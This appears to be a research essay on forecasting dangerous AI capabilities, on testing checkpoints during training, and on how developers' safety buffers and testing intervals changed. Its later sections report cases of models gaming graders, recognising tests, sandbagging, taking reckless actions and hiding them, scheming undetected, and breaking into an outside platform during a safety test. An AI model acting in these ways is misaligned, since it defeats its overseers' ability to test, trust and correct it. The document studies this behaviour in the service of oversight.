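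A short RL run may end before there is any sign of the ceiling that success rates approach. One form of the S-curve for the success rate *R* after an amount *C* of RL compute is:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate before RL, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model is halfway from *R*<sub>0</sub> to *A*, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose two training methods both start at zero and *B* is 1. The first has a ceiling of 40% and reaches half of it after 100 units of compute. The second has a ceiling of 80% and reaches half of it after 200. After 10 units, their success rates are 3.6% and 3.8%, a difference that few tests could detect. After 1,000 units, they are 36% and 67%.

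A pilot run therefore gives little information about the ceiling until its curve begins to bend. Predicting pretraining loss requires less, because a straight line on logarithmic axes is often enough.

### Forecasts from published models

Outsiders can't run a developer's pilots, but they can look for trends among existing models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of doing this on 38 models, using older models to predict newer ones. The best method estimated a model's general ability from its release date, then used that estimate to predict its score on a benchmark. Its typical error was 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when the researchers started from training compute. Release dates probably did better because they also reflect improvements in how models are built.

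Pimpale and colleagues then forecast that AI agents at the start of 2026 would have a success rate of 54% at fixing real software problems with simple tools and 87% with the best available ones. When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved about 33% of the problems with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Better tools raised the success rate by several times the method's typical error, so a forecast has to specify how hard people will try to bring out what the model can do.

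*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by forecasting a score close to the best that anyone gets from a given amount of pretraining. It uses scores from about 7,000 models, many of them versions of the same base model, to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, this was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics.

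They also checked whether these limits held for later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the predicted limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising as people found better ways to train models after pretraining. A forecast based on compute can become too low within months for a capability like that, even if it was correct at first.

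### Rare behaviour in a finished model

Other forecasts extrapolate over the number of times people use a model. A model might refuse all of the thousand dangerous requests in a test, but comply with one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each request, even if that probability is tiny. It then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

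Forecasts based on 900 requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk among 90,000 requests in 86% of the misuse cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly reports that estimates from 30% of a set of rephrased harmful requests reliably predicted the risk from the other 70%.

These methods need a finished model, so they can't warn a developer before training. But they show that the underlying probability can be measurable even when a test result is zero. A developer could measure the same probabilities in its pilot models and see how they change with training compute. Jones and colleagues did not test whether that trend is regular enough to extrapolate.

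### Capabilities without a good benchmark

The most accurate forecasts above are for tests with known answers and automatic scoring. Parts of cybersecurity come close to this, since a program can check whether an AI agent has broken into a test system. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt as a hint and letting the agent finish, but they have not tried this. The method could be expensive at the frontier, where they estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test costs $3,000 to $5,000.

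Forecasting is much harder for biological weapons. Hints need a worked solution and fine-tuning needs examples, so a developer would have to assemble the instructions it wants to keep out of circulation. It could use one of the harmless substitute tasks mentioned earlier, but the forecast's accuracy would be limited by how well the substitute represents the real task.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this. They define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Researchers would measure uplift on a range of harmless tasks and test whether results on one predict results on similar ones. As an example of a passing standard, they suggest that results on the substitute task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on the other, which would still leave up to three-quarters unexplained.

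Trials with human participants can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues would also use past trials to estimate how uplift depends on ordinary benchmark scores. A developer could then use pilot runs to predict its next model's benchmark scores, and use those scores to predict uplift. But the second prediction adds its own error to the forecast. The problem of scores near zero also returns. If none of the older models gave people measurable help, the trials contain no trend from which to estimate how uplift will grow.

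Another difficulty is the size of the models tested. The larger of the two models whose scores Bhagia and colleagues forecast used 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than 1/250 of the compute used in the largest training runs. Meta published a forecast for the biggest version of Llama 3, which used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but only for one test, ARC-Challenge. Developers can run bigger pilots of their own, but outsiders have little evidence of how accurate the resulting forecasts are.

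Pilot runs also can't resolve the disagreement over which level of ability counts as dangerous, which was the largest source of error in the earlier worked example. Even an accurate forecast gives the developer only a predicted score. A pilot with a thousandth of the compute may help predict that the large model will be able to deceive its testers, but if the pilot can't deceive them itself, researchers can't use it to study how a model with that ability behaves.

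## Can checkpoints taken during a run give earlier warning?

Checkpoints from the large run are better models to study than small pilots. Developers regularly save these copies of the partly trained model and can test them while training continues. When a run uses ten times the last model's compute, its checkpoints cover the levels in between, including the 3 and 6 units at which the developer in the first example had no model.

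### How quickly training moves on

Suppose a run lasts 90 days and uses compute at a steady rate, and a full set of dangerous-capability tests takes two weeks. The table shows when the run reaches each level and how far it has gone by the time the test results arrive.

| Compute relative to the previous model | Day reached | Day results arrive | Compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 23 | 2.6 times |
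| 2 times | 18 | 32 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 36 | 50 | 5.6 times |
| 8 times | 72 | 86 | 9.6 times |

Each doubling of compute takes as long as all the training before it, so the last doubling, from 5 to 10 times the previous model's compute, takes half the run. Test results from early checkpoints therefore go out of date much faster than results from late ones. Compute grows 2.6-fold during a test that starts on day 9, but only 1.2-fold during a test of the same length that starts on day 72.

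Suppose the threshold is at 3 times the previous model's compute, which the run passes on day 27. The developer tests each time compute doubles, the interval that OpenAI originally chose for effective compute, according to *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The test that starts on day 18 detects nothing. The test that starts on day 36 detects the capability, but the results arrive on day 50, when training has used 1.9 times the threshold compute. If the developer had tested only the finished model, it would have learned of the capability on day 104, with a model at 3.3 times the threshold.

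The developer could also stop training while it waits. Four two-week pauses would add 56 days to the run. If the computing for a 90-day run costs $500 million, leaving the chips idle for two weeks would cost about $78 million, though they could do other work for some of that time. A faster test would cost less than a pause. If the test on day 36 took two days and training continued, the run would be at only 4.2 times the previous compute when the results came in.

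### Cooling down a copy

A checkpoint can also make the finished model look weaker than it will be. One reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. A high rate gives fast progress but keeps the parameters jumping around, so developers lower it towards the end of the run to let the model settle, which reduces the loss further. A checkpoint from the middle of the run doesn't show this late reduction. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a reduction of only 2% would be equivalent to using 1.5 times the compute.

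Many developers lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, following a cosine curve. The alternative is to keep it constant until a short cooldown at the end. In experiments from *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine schedule almost exactly. Longer runs needed a smaller share, and in a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps (5%) was nearly enough to match the cosine schedule.

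With a constant learning rate, the developer can copy the model at any point, cool down the copy and test it while the original keeps training at the higher rate. If the cooldown makes up 5% of each copy's training, cooling down copies from days 9, 18, 36 and 72 would take about 7 days on all the chips in total, or 8% of the run. At 20%, it would take 34 days, or 38% of the run. With a 5% cooldown, the copy from day 36 would need about two days on all the chips, or nineteen days on a tenth of them, which is longer than the test itself.

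Bhagia and colleagues had to do something similar with one of the models whose scores they forecast. Its run had ended at 3.9 trillion tokens, although its learning-rate schedule was set for 5 trillion, so they trained it on another 50 billion while lowering the rate. This added only 1.3% to the run, but the cosine schedule had already lowered the rate to about a fifth of its peak.

Uncooled checkpoints may still be good enough for comparing models. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports an experiment on 100-million-parameter models whose learning rates rose at different speeds at the start of training. Their ranking by loss mostly stayed the same after a cooldown. Much less is known about how a cooldown affects particular abilities. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) covers only loss and leaves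 the effect on practical tasks and behaviour to future work.

### A large model early in its training

On day 9 the new model has had as much compute as the previous one, but it is probably a bigger model that has seen less data. A smaller model would have made better use of the same compute. The Chinchilla law, the standard formula mentioned earlier, gives an estimate of the difference. It has the same form as the formula that Bhagia and colleagues fitted to task loss:

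$$L - E = \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the floor. If the developer has chosen the best balance of size and data for the full run, the first term at the end of training is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the second. If the second term is set to 1, the two terms add up to 1.82. At the 10% mark, the first term is the same but the second is larger by a factor of 10<sup>0.28</sup> = 1.91, so they add up to 2.73.

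Combining the two exponents shows that, for models with the best balance, the total varies as compute to the power of −0.154. A well-balanced model would therefore reach a total of 2.73 with 7.2% (1/13.8) of the full run's compute. The checkpoint used 10% to reach the same total, about 1.4 times as much. If both exponents were 0.35, the ratio would be about 1.6.

In the 90-day run, the new model would match the previous one's loss on day 12 instead of day 9. It would reach the equivalent of 2, 4 and 8 times the previous compute on days 21, 38 and 72, so the penalty is nearly gone by the middle of the run.

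The penalty may not exist for models that developers train on more data than the Chinchilla balance recommends, usually because smaller models are cheaper to run. The two models in the forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues were trained on about 29 and 19 times the recommended amount of data. A tenth of the way through training, both had already been trained on more than the recommended amount.

### What later training adds

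Post-training makes a much larger difference than an unfinished cooldown or a lack of data. It accounts for much of the 25- to 43-fold gap in effective compute between GPT-4o and o3. A raw checkpoint with four times the previous model's compute could easily do worse than the previous finished model on a task that needs long reasoning.

The developer can apply its existing fine-tuning and RL methods to a copy of each checkpoint. Fine-tuning takes little compute, but RL can take far more. If RL took 3.75% as much compute as each copy's pretraining, as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, full RL on copies from days 9, 18, 36 and 72 would take about 5 days on all the chips. If it took as much compute as pretraining, as for Grok 4, it would take 135 days, one and a half times as long as the run.

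A developer will therefore probably give most checkpoints a shortened version of RL, or none. If such a checkpoint has a dangerous capability, the finished model almost certainly will too, unless later training removes it. If the checkpoint lacks the capability, that is much weaker evidence that the finished model will lack it, because RL can bring out abilities that were nearly absent before, as it did in the chess experiments.

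### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. When Bhagia and colleagues fitted their curves, they smoothed the results over five neighbouring checkpoints and discarded the first 10% of each run because it was too noisy. In the 90-day example, that 10% would be the nine days before the new model reaches the previous one's compute. The fluctuations were larger on the two ARC tests, where the forecasts were furthest off.

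Real progress late in a run can be smaller than the sampling error in a benchmark score. If MMLU scores rose as fast as they did between the two large models in that study, they would rise by about 0.7 points in the last 18 days of the run. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so sampling error at a score of 50% is about 0.8 points either way. On OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, it is about 4.4 points. Comparing checkpoints on the same questions cancels some of this error, but a test of 50 difficult hacking tasks would still be far too small to show a change of a few points.

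Averaging five checkpoints would cut the noise by a bit more than half if the fluctuations were independent. With daily checkpoints, the average would describe the model as it was two days earlier. That lag matters little on day 72, but on day 9 it is a large part of the run so far.

### Testing more often near the old frontier

*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) objected that developers tested at steady or lengthening intervals during training. It proposed automatic checks that become more frequent as a model approaches the previous frontier, for example at exponentially shorter intervals after 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The checks would start with loss, which is easy to measure, then move on to general benchmarks and dangerous capabilities. Training would stop automatically if the checks found a sudden jump, or if early results suggested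 that the finished model would be far beyond the frontier. Hillebrandt also wanted a ban on training past 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a level the largest runs have since exceeded.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests the similar trigger of testing a model when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or afterwards. This avoids guessing how a checkpoint's compute compares with the old model's, but a checkpoint that has had no RL might not pass the old model until well after day 12.

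In the 90-day run, the percentage increase in compute between daily checks would shrink over time. Compute grows by 11% on the day after day 9, but by only about 1% on the last day. Extra checks would help the developer most just after the run passes the old frontier, because the daily increases beyond the frontier are largest then.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each of 80 daily checks had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one during the run would be 98%. Bringing that down to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,600 for each check. Hillebrandt recommends a statistical correction for repeated testing, but a stricter standard makes a real jump easier to miss. Before stopping a $500 million run, the developer would probably need either a person to review each alarm or a second, more accurate test that runs automatically.

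### Checkpoints during reinforcement learning

RL begins after pretraining, so most of the problems with early checkpoints no longer apply. But a developer that tests at every doubling of total compute may not test during RL at all. At DeepSeek's ratio, RL adds only 3.75% to the total. Even if RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the total doubles only when RL ends.

Capability can rise quickly in that time. Suppose success follows the S-curve from the previous section, with a ceiling of 80% and a steepness of 1, and the RL stage is five times as long as the model needs to get halfway to the ceiling. Success then rises from zero to 40% in the first fifth of the stage, and to 67% by the end. At DeepSeek's ratio, that first fifth adds 0.75% to total compute. If the stage lasts three weeks, the first fifth takes about four days. A two-week test started on the first day would therefore describe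 a model much less capable than the current one by the time the results arrived. Developers would do better to set the intervals between tests by RL compute, or by scores on a quick automatic benchmark.

RL can change a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured satisfying their grader over following users' instructions as RL went on. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested 1–2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for experimental models trained with RL. Those figures come from different models, so they do not measure how much RL alone contributed. But a later checkpoint that detects it is being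 tested may behave better in the test than in use.

If a warning during RL reveals that a model is learning to cheat because of a faulty grader, the developer can fix the grader and resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. The developer loses only the training done since that checkpoint.

### Which snapshots developers test

Developers describe some of this testing in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several snapshots from different points in training. Some had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Helpful-only snapshots matter for measuring dangerous capabilities because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for inability. Anthropic also tested the final release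 candidate.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* discusses the card's part on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging or refusal. The transcripts came from the dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. The commentary expresses doubt that developers can count on this for much longer.

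Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber abilities, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. But some of the published benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5, and these results led some people to conclude that Mythos was nothing special.

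If we treat Mythos and GPT-5.5 as equally old, the April version was four or five months of normal progress ahead of the early checkpoint. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, that equals a 2.1- to 2.5-fold increase in effective compute. Anthropic first gave its staff an early version on 24 February, so if that was the checkpoint, the improvement took about two months at most. A developer relying on results from such a checkpoint would need to include a factor of this size in its safety buffer.

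*Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Some earlier versions also seemed to hide that they had done so. Further training may have removed this behaviour or made it harder to detect, and it would be difficult to tell which by testing only the final model.

### The case against waiting for the final checkpoint

This second possibility is central to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), which is concerned with scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model will miss scheming if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might be worse at choosing when to misbehave, or its reasoning might be easier to follow, so tests could detect the scheming.

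The developer's own fixes could also hide the evidence. If it finds alarming reasoning in a checkpoint, it might train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but enough of them would in effect train the model to hide such reasoning. Apollo therefore wants outside reviewers to see the checkpoints, what the developer found at each stage, and what it changed. If two neighbouring checkpoints behave very differently, the reviewers could examine just the training data used between them. Apollo is very uncertain how much easier scheming is to detect during training, and no one has yet found a scheming model of this kind in practice.

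Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) makes a broader case against relying on tests of the finished model. First, a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't judge by testing a finished model. Third, models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

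The same incident is a reason to be cautious about testing more checkpoints. The break-in happened during a test, so each additional test of a model that can hack gives it another chance to break into a system unless the developer can contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research systems brought great cost and delay, and estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much compute as running it.

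Compared with that, the computing for the tests may be cheap. At the $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt mentioned earlier for the UK institute's cyber test, ten attempts on each of four checkpoints would cost $120,000 to $200,000, less than 0.05% of a $500 million run. Good tests are expensive to build, though. One evaluation company told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers are also short of time, and some said they now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

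Apollo answers the objection about delay by saying that testing during training, unlike testing just before release, can happen alongside the developer's other work. This can avoid delaying the release, but training continues while the tests run. If the tests are slow, the developer must either pause training until the results arrive or let the model train further before acting on them.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because competitors could use a large collection of a model's raw reasoning to train their own models. Apollo proposes keeping the analysis on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them. It would start more simply, with the developer running a fixed set of outside tests on its own checkpoints and returning the transcripts. Developers could do this immediately, but evaluators could not follow up on anything unexpected. Apollo plans to carry out training-run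 assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) says that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow METR to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest RL run so far and choose what to investigate. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints and training data. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

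GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, recommends that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. A 90-day run could begin and end between two of those reports, so a warning about a model still in training would have to reach the developer through the separate escalation procedures that GovAI recommends.

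## What testing intervals and safety margins have developers adopted?

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a rule for how much effective compute could grow before they would test their models again. By February 2026, all three had dropped their compute-growth figures.

### Anthropic's first rule

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It promised to test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

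The policy also set a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests would give a positive result at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. Anthropic said it might otherwise overshoot a threshold because models come in discrete sizes and because thorough tests, which usually require fine-tuning, take time. It made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue during the tests.

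Suppose the threshold is at 60 units of effective compute, so the alarm level is 10. A model tested just below 10 units passes, and the next test comes at just under 40. The threshold is only about 1.5 times that level. In the 90-day run described earlier, compute grew 1.4-fold during a two-week test that began on day 36. The same growth here would take the model from 40 units to 56 before anyone had the results.

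That leaves almost no margin for abilities that the tests fail to bring out. By the buffer inequality given earlier, a fourfold testing interval and a fivefold gain from better elicitation require a buffer of 20 (4 × 5), even with perfect measurement and instant results. That would lower the alarm level from 10 units to 3.

The policy's rule on cheap post-training techniques reduced this problem, but the remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover new techniques, errors in the tests, and training that continued while the tests ran. Anthropic later estimated informally that post-training improvements were worth a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.3 in three months. A margin of 1.5 covers those improvements alone, but not the added training during a two-week test in a fast run.

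If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would have to put the next level's security measures in place or pause training. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them, then revise the policy, perhaps to require more frequent tests. If the warning had come too early, with a buffer larger than a factor of six, Anthropic could write new tests and resume training. The company therefore treated the factor of six as a target and did not intend to be much more cautious than that.

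### Why a factor of four?

Anthropic explained why the buffer had to exceed the testing interval, but its evaluation protocol doesn't show how it chose a sixfold buffer or a fourfold interval. It suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of compute. With a sixfold buffer, a twofold interval leaves a factor of 3 for everything else the buffer must cover, compared with 1.5 for a fourfold interval. In a 90-day run that uses ten times the last model's compute at a steady rate, a fourfold interval requires one test before the end, on day 36, while a twofold interval requires three, on days 18, 36 and 72.

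Each extra test takes staff time, and a rushed test may miss more than a careful one. But a longer interval is justified only if capabilities improve smoothly enough for testers to foresee a threshold when a model has used a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

Some evidence from pilot runs is discouraging. The Delphi models' scores on school mathematics problems rise by about 14 points on average with a fourfold increase in compute, enough to take a model from almost always failing to solving one problem in seven. That success rate may be enough for a dangerous task that someone can attempt many times.

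Anthropic proposed to track effective compute by measures such as loss on a test set, which could miss a larger jump in capability from RL. The three-month rule was the only part of the schedule that reliably covered gains from RL.

For pretraining too, the three-month interval would ordinarily have triggered tests before the compute interval did. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes between seven and eight months to grow fourfold, and at least two of the three-monthly tests would take place in that time. The compute interval mattered mainly when a single training run used far more effective compute than the company's previous model.

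### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI chose a shorter interval than Anthropic. In its draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. With a fivefold elicitation gain, a twofold interval requires a tenfold buffer, half of what Anthropic's interval requires.

The version that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 has no compute interval. Instead, OpenAI assesses a model before deployment if it could plausibly reach a new capability threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with preset scores that indicate the model may have crossed the threshold, and then checks the result through slower investigations, such as work with outside experts. An upcoming release triggers the main assessment under this version, whereas the 2023 rule could trigger one in the middle of training. OpenAI's September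 2026 position on frontier RL runs moves back towards checks during training.

Google DeepMind chose the longest interval. Its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval would have used up Anthropic's buffer, and allowing for a fivefold gain from elicitation would require a 30-fold buffer. Google DeepMind planned "early warning" tests that would leave an adequate buffer, but did not specify its size.

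In February 2025 the company replaced the sixfold interval with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. Each early warning test now has an alert threshold, a score at which a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. This ties the safety margin to the testing interval, as the inequality does. However, outsiders cannot check whether the margin is large enough unless they know when the next round will be and how much growth the company expects before then.

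| Policy | Date | Growth in effective compute between tests | Time-based rule | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | September 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | 6-fold |
| OpenAI, draft | December 2023 | 2-fold | – | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 | May 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No figure |
| Anthropic, version 2 | October 2024 | 4-fold | 6 months of post-training progress | No figure |
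| Google DeepMind, version 2 | February 2025 | No figure | "Regularly" | No figure |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | No figure | Before deployment | No figure |
| Anthropic, version 3 | February 2026 | No figure | Risk Report every 3–6 months | No figure |

### Anthropic drops the buffer

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. A review of the policy's first year in Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) helps to explain the change. The most recent tests had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the delay had improved them because its teams used the extra time to bring out more of what the models could do. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

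A longer testing interval can reduce the required buffer if testers use the extra time to improve elicitation. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute increases 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six. With a fivefold elicitation gap, testing every three months requires a buffer of about 9. If six months of work reduced the gap to a factor of 2, the required buffer would fall to 6. The longer interval requires a smaller buffer as long as the extra time reduces the gap from 5 to less than about 2.9. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much its elicitation improved, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the longer interval reduced the buffer it needs.

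The review also found that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought the risk was small while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

This was a problem with the buffer itself, and more frequent testing would not have solved it. To set an alarm at a sixth of the threshold compute, a developer has to know what score at that level of compute would show that models are on course to become dangerous. That requires a reliable scaling curve for the dangerous capability, and pilot runs do not yet produce reliable curves even for some ordinary benchmarks.

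Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to argue that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely available post-training methods. The argument had to assume that attackers could steal the model, remove its safety training and fine-tune it. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The requirement also creates a safety margin, but nobody can state its size in advance.

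For automated AI research, Anthropic used an easier ability as an early marker. As long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company would assume that it couldn't automate research either. Such a marker doesn't have to be converted into compute, but it gives useful warning only if models take a reasonable time to get from the marker to the threshold.

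The policy also called for testing to finish, ideally, within about a month of the fourfold increase or six-month mark. If testing showed that a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

Version 2's new schedule no longer fitted within the old buffer. Version 2 measured effective compute during pretraining and counted post-training progress separately, by elapsed time. Anthropic estimated that post-training produces threefold gains per year, which makes six months of progress worth a factor of 1.7. Combined with just under a fourfold increase in effective compute during pretraining, a model could improve by the equivalent of almost 7-fold without triggering a full assessment, compared with about 5.3-fold on the three-month schedule.

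Post-training can also improve models faster than Anthropic assumed. At OpenAI's average pace between GPT-4o and o3, six months of progress amounted to a 6- to 8-fold gain.

Under its new schedule, Anthropic promised to "routinely" carry out preliminary checks, which would determine whether a model needed a full assessment. One critic, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected to the word "routinely" and called the schedule weaker than the original. The critic wanted a full assessment at least every six months, which would have left less to the company's judgement.

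### Reports instead of intervals

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has neither a compute interval nor a buffer. Under the current version, 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the abilities and behaviour of the company's models, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) confirmed this timetable in October.

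Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it then has 30 days to publish. A company may use a model for months before selling it, and a policy based only on releases would not cover that period. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and the policy gives no number.

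The deadline also applies to publishing rather than testing, so Anthropic may test much more often than it reports. It also publishes a system card with every new model. But each report may describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so the information outsiders get from it could be seven months old just before the next report. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute increases 3.6-fold in seven months.

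A timetable also becomes less protective when progress speeds up. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and the policy gives the example of effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. At the faster rate, effective compute would grow ninefold in the six months between two reports. Testing after every fourfold increase would mean a test about every four months at the faster rate and about every eight at the slower one, so the schedule would adjust automatically, provided that the company could measure effective compute.

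Anthropic has not ruled out such jumps. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

Regulators have also avoided fixed compute intervals. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's development and use. Developers may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other changes, such as giving the model new tools. They must also include a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities their tests did not reveal. The Code lets developers decide the size of both the interval and the margin. California's SB 53 law requires quarterly risk reports, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund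 for the research group GovAI.

### The argument over flexibility

In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic puts much of the blame on the science of testing. The company had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but found that models could approach one without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

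A serious objection to a fixed interval is that if a decisive test takes longer than the interval, the developer can meet its schedule only with weaker tests. At ninefold annual growth, a study that takes eight months outlasts a fourfold interval. A twofold interval looks safer but would allow less than four months for testing.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues against rigid commitments more generally. He says a company that predicts the future poorly may commit itself to work that does little for safety, and its staff may then follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. The hurried three-month tests seem to be a mild example.

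METR's original advice, as Karnofsky quotes it, already allowed a developer to keep scaling if its competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the risk. The developer would have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe, and it would still need rigorous tests. Karnofsky now thinks this advice overestimated how much the world could learn about the danger from such tests.

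Anthropic's other main reason for the rewrite was competition. It said that if it paused to meet its own standards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. Williams and Freund find this convincing, and add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. They were critical of the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively, partly because Risk Reports also cover models that the company uses only internally.

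The competition argument applies much better to pauses than to tests, because a developer that stops a run can lose its lead, while testing a few extra checkpoints costs little compared with the run itself. Anthropic could have dropped its commitment to pause and kept the fourfold interval, and it gave no separate reason in the announcement for removing the interval. The difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities better explains the removal of the buffer than the removal of the interval, since a company can test on schedule even when it is unsure what the results mean.

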